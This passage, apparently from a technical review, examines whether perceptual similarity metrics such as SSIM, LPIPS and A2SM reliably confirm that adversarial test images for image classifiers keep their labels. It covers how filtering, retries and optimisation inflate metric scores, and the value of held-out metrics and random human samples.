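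Hameed and György claim that their attacks consistently produce better-looking images. Their main evidence is higher SSIM, which is circular because the attacks were designed to keep SSIM high. The rest is their own inspection of examples, many chosen for having the lowest scores, and they did not ask anyone else to rate the images.

There is better evidence that an SSIM search helps to preserve labels. When Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to guide their searches on CIFAR-10, people labelled the high-SSIM images far more accurately than low-SSIM images at the same pixel distance. SSIM was therefore still related to labels after being optimised, although in one study people's accuracy was still 12 percentage points lower than on the originals.

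Hameed and György could see changes in CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more, so the same evidence does not support the claim that the changes are invisible. They found that a score of about 0.7 was usually enough for the object to remain recognisable, but that limit would not be safe for digits, because the 5 that became a 6 in the earlier example scored at least 0.755.

### Ignoring, filtering or optimising the score

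How far these results apply to a tester depends on what the generator does with the metric.

The rating experiments with fixed sets of images are directly relevant when the generator does not use the metric and the tester scores the images only after the search has finished, provided that the seeds and the kinds of change are similar. A2SM's high correlations apply to this case, and its inventors recommend using it this way. Some risk remains when the metric and the system under test use similar networks.

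If the tester filters the output, the generator does not use the score, and the tester keeps only images above a threshold. The error rates measured on unfiltered output still apply if the tool makes one attempt per seed, but they become misleading if it keeps trying until an image passes. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 seeds lead to valid failures and 200 to invalid ones, and that the check accepts 90% of valid images and 5% of invalid ones. With one attempt per seed, it accepts 720 valid images and 10 invalid ones, so 1.4% of accepted images are invalid. With up to 20 independent attempts per seed, nearly all 800 valid seeds produce an accepted image, but so do about 128 (64%) of the invalid ones. The same check then yields an invalid share of about 14%.

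There is little direct evidence on filtering. Hameed and György also ran an ordinary pixel attack for 20 steps and kept the successful version with the highest SSIM. At a minimum SSIM of 0.8, this raised the attack's success rate by about 6 to 11%. Filtering therefore makes the metric easier to satisfy, but nobody asked people whether the selected images were better.

If the generator optimises a metric or uses it as a limit, the metric's correlation with human ratings on fixed image sets gives little assurance. The attacks on A2SM and the no-reference metrics show that scores can rise without the image improving. The best human evidence is from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose participants noticed one attack's changes three times as often as another's at the same LPIPS limit. A threshold for an optimised metric therefore has to be set using images from the same search, and reset if the search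 becomes stronger.

### What a held-out metric or a human sample adds

A held-out metric, which plays no part in generating or selecting the images, can show that a search has exploited the first metric. In Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test, the stronger attack on LPIPS reversed 43% of the rankings that LPIPS with VGG features had got right, but only 26% of SSIM's and 12% of L2's. SEGA likewise worked better when the hidden metric resembled the known ones. A tester who optimises a learned metric should therefore hold out a different kind of metric, such as PSNR.

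The second metric stays useful only if its results do not feed back into the search. A tester who adjusts the generator until the held-out score looks good is optimising that score too, just more slowly. Two metrics can also miss the same errors: if neither recognises digits, both may accept a 5 that has become a 6.

People can catch that error, and having them check a random sample of the accepted failures gives a bound on the share that are invalid, however the search used the metric. The tester has to draw the sample after the search and all retries have finished, because an earlier sample would miss images the search later found by exploiting the score.

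The tester can also borrow from the maximum differentiation method and first show raters the accepted images that the main metric scores highly and the held-out metric scores badly. This should find mistakes faster than random sampling, but these images don't represent the whole set, so the tester still needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.
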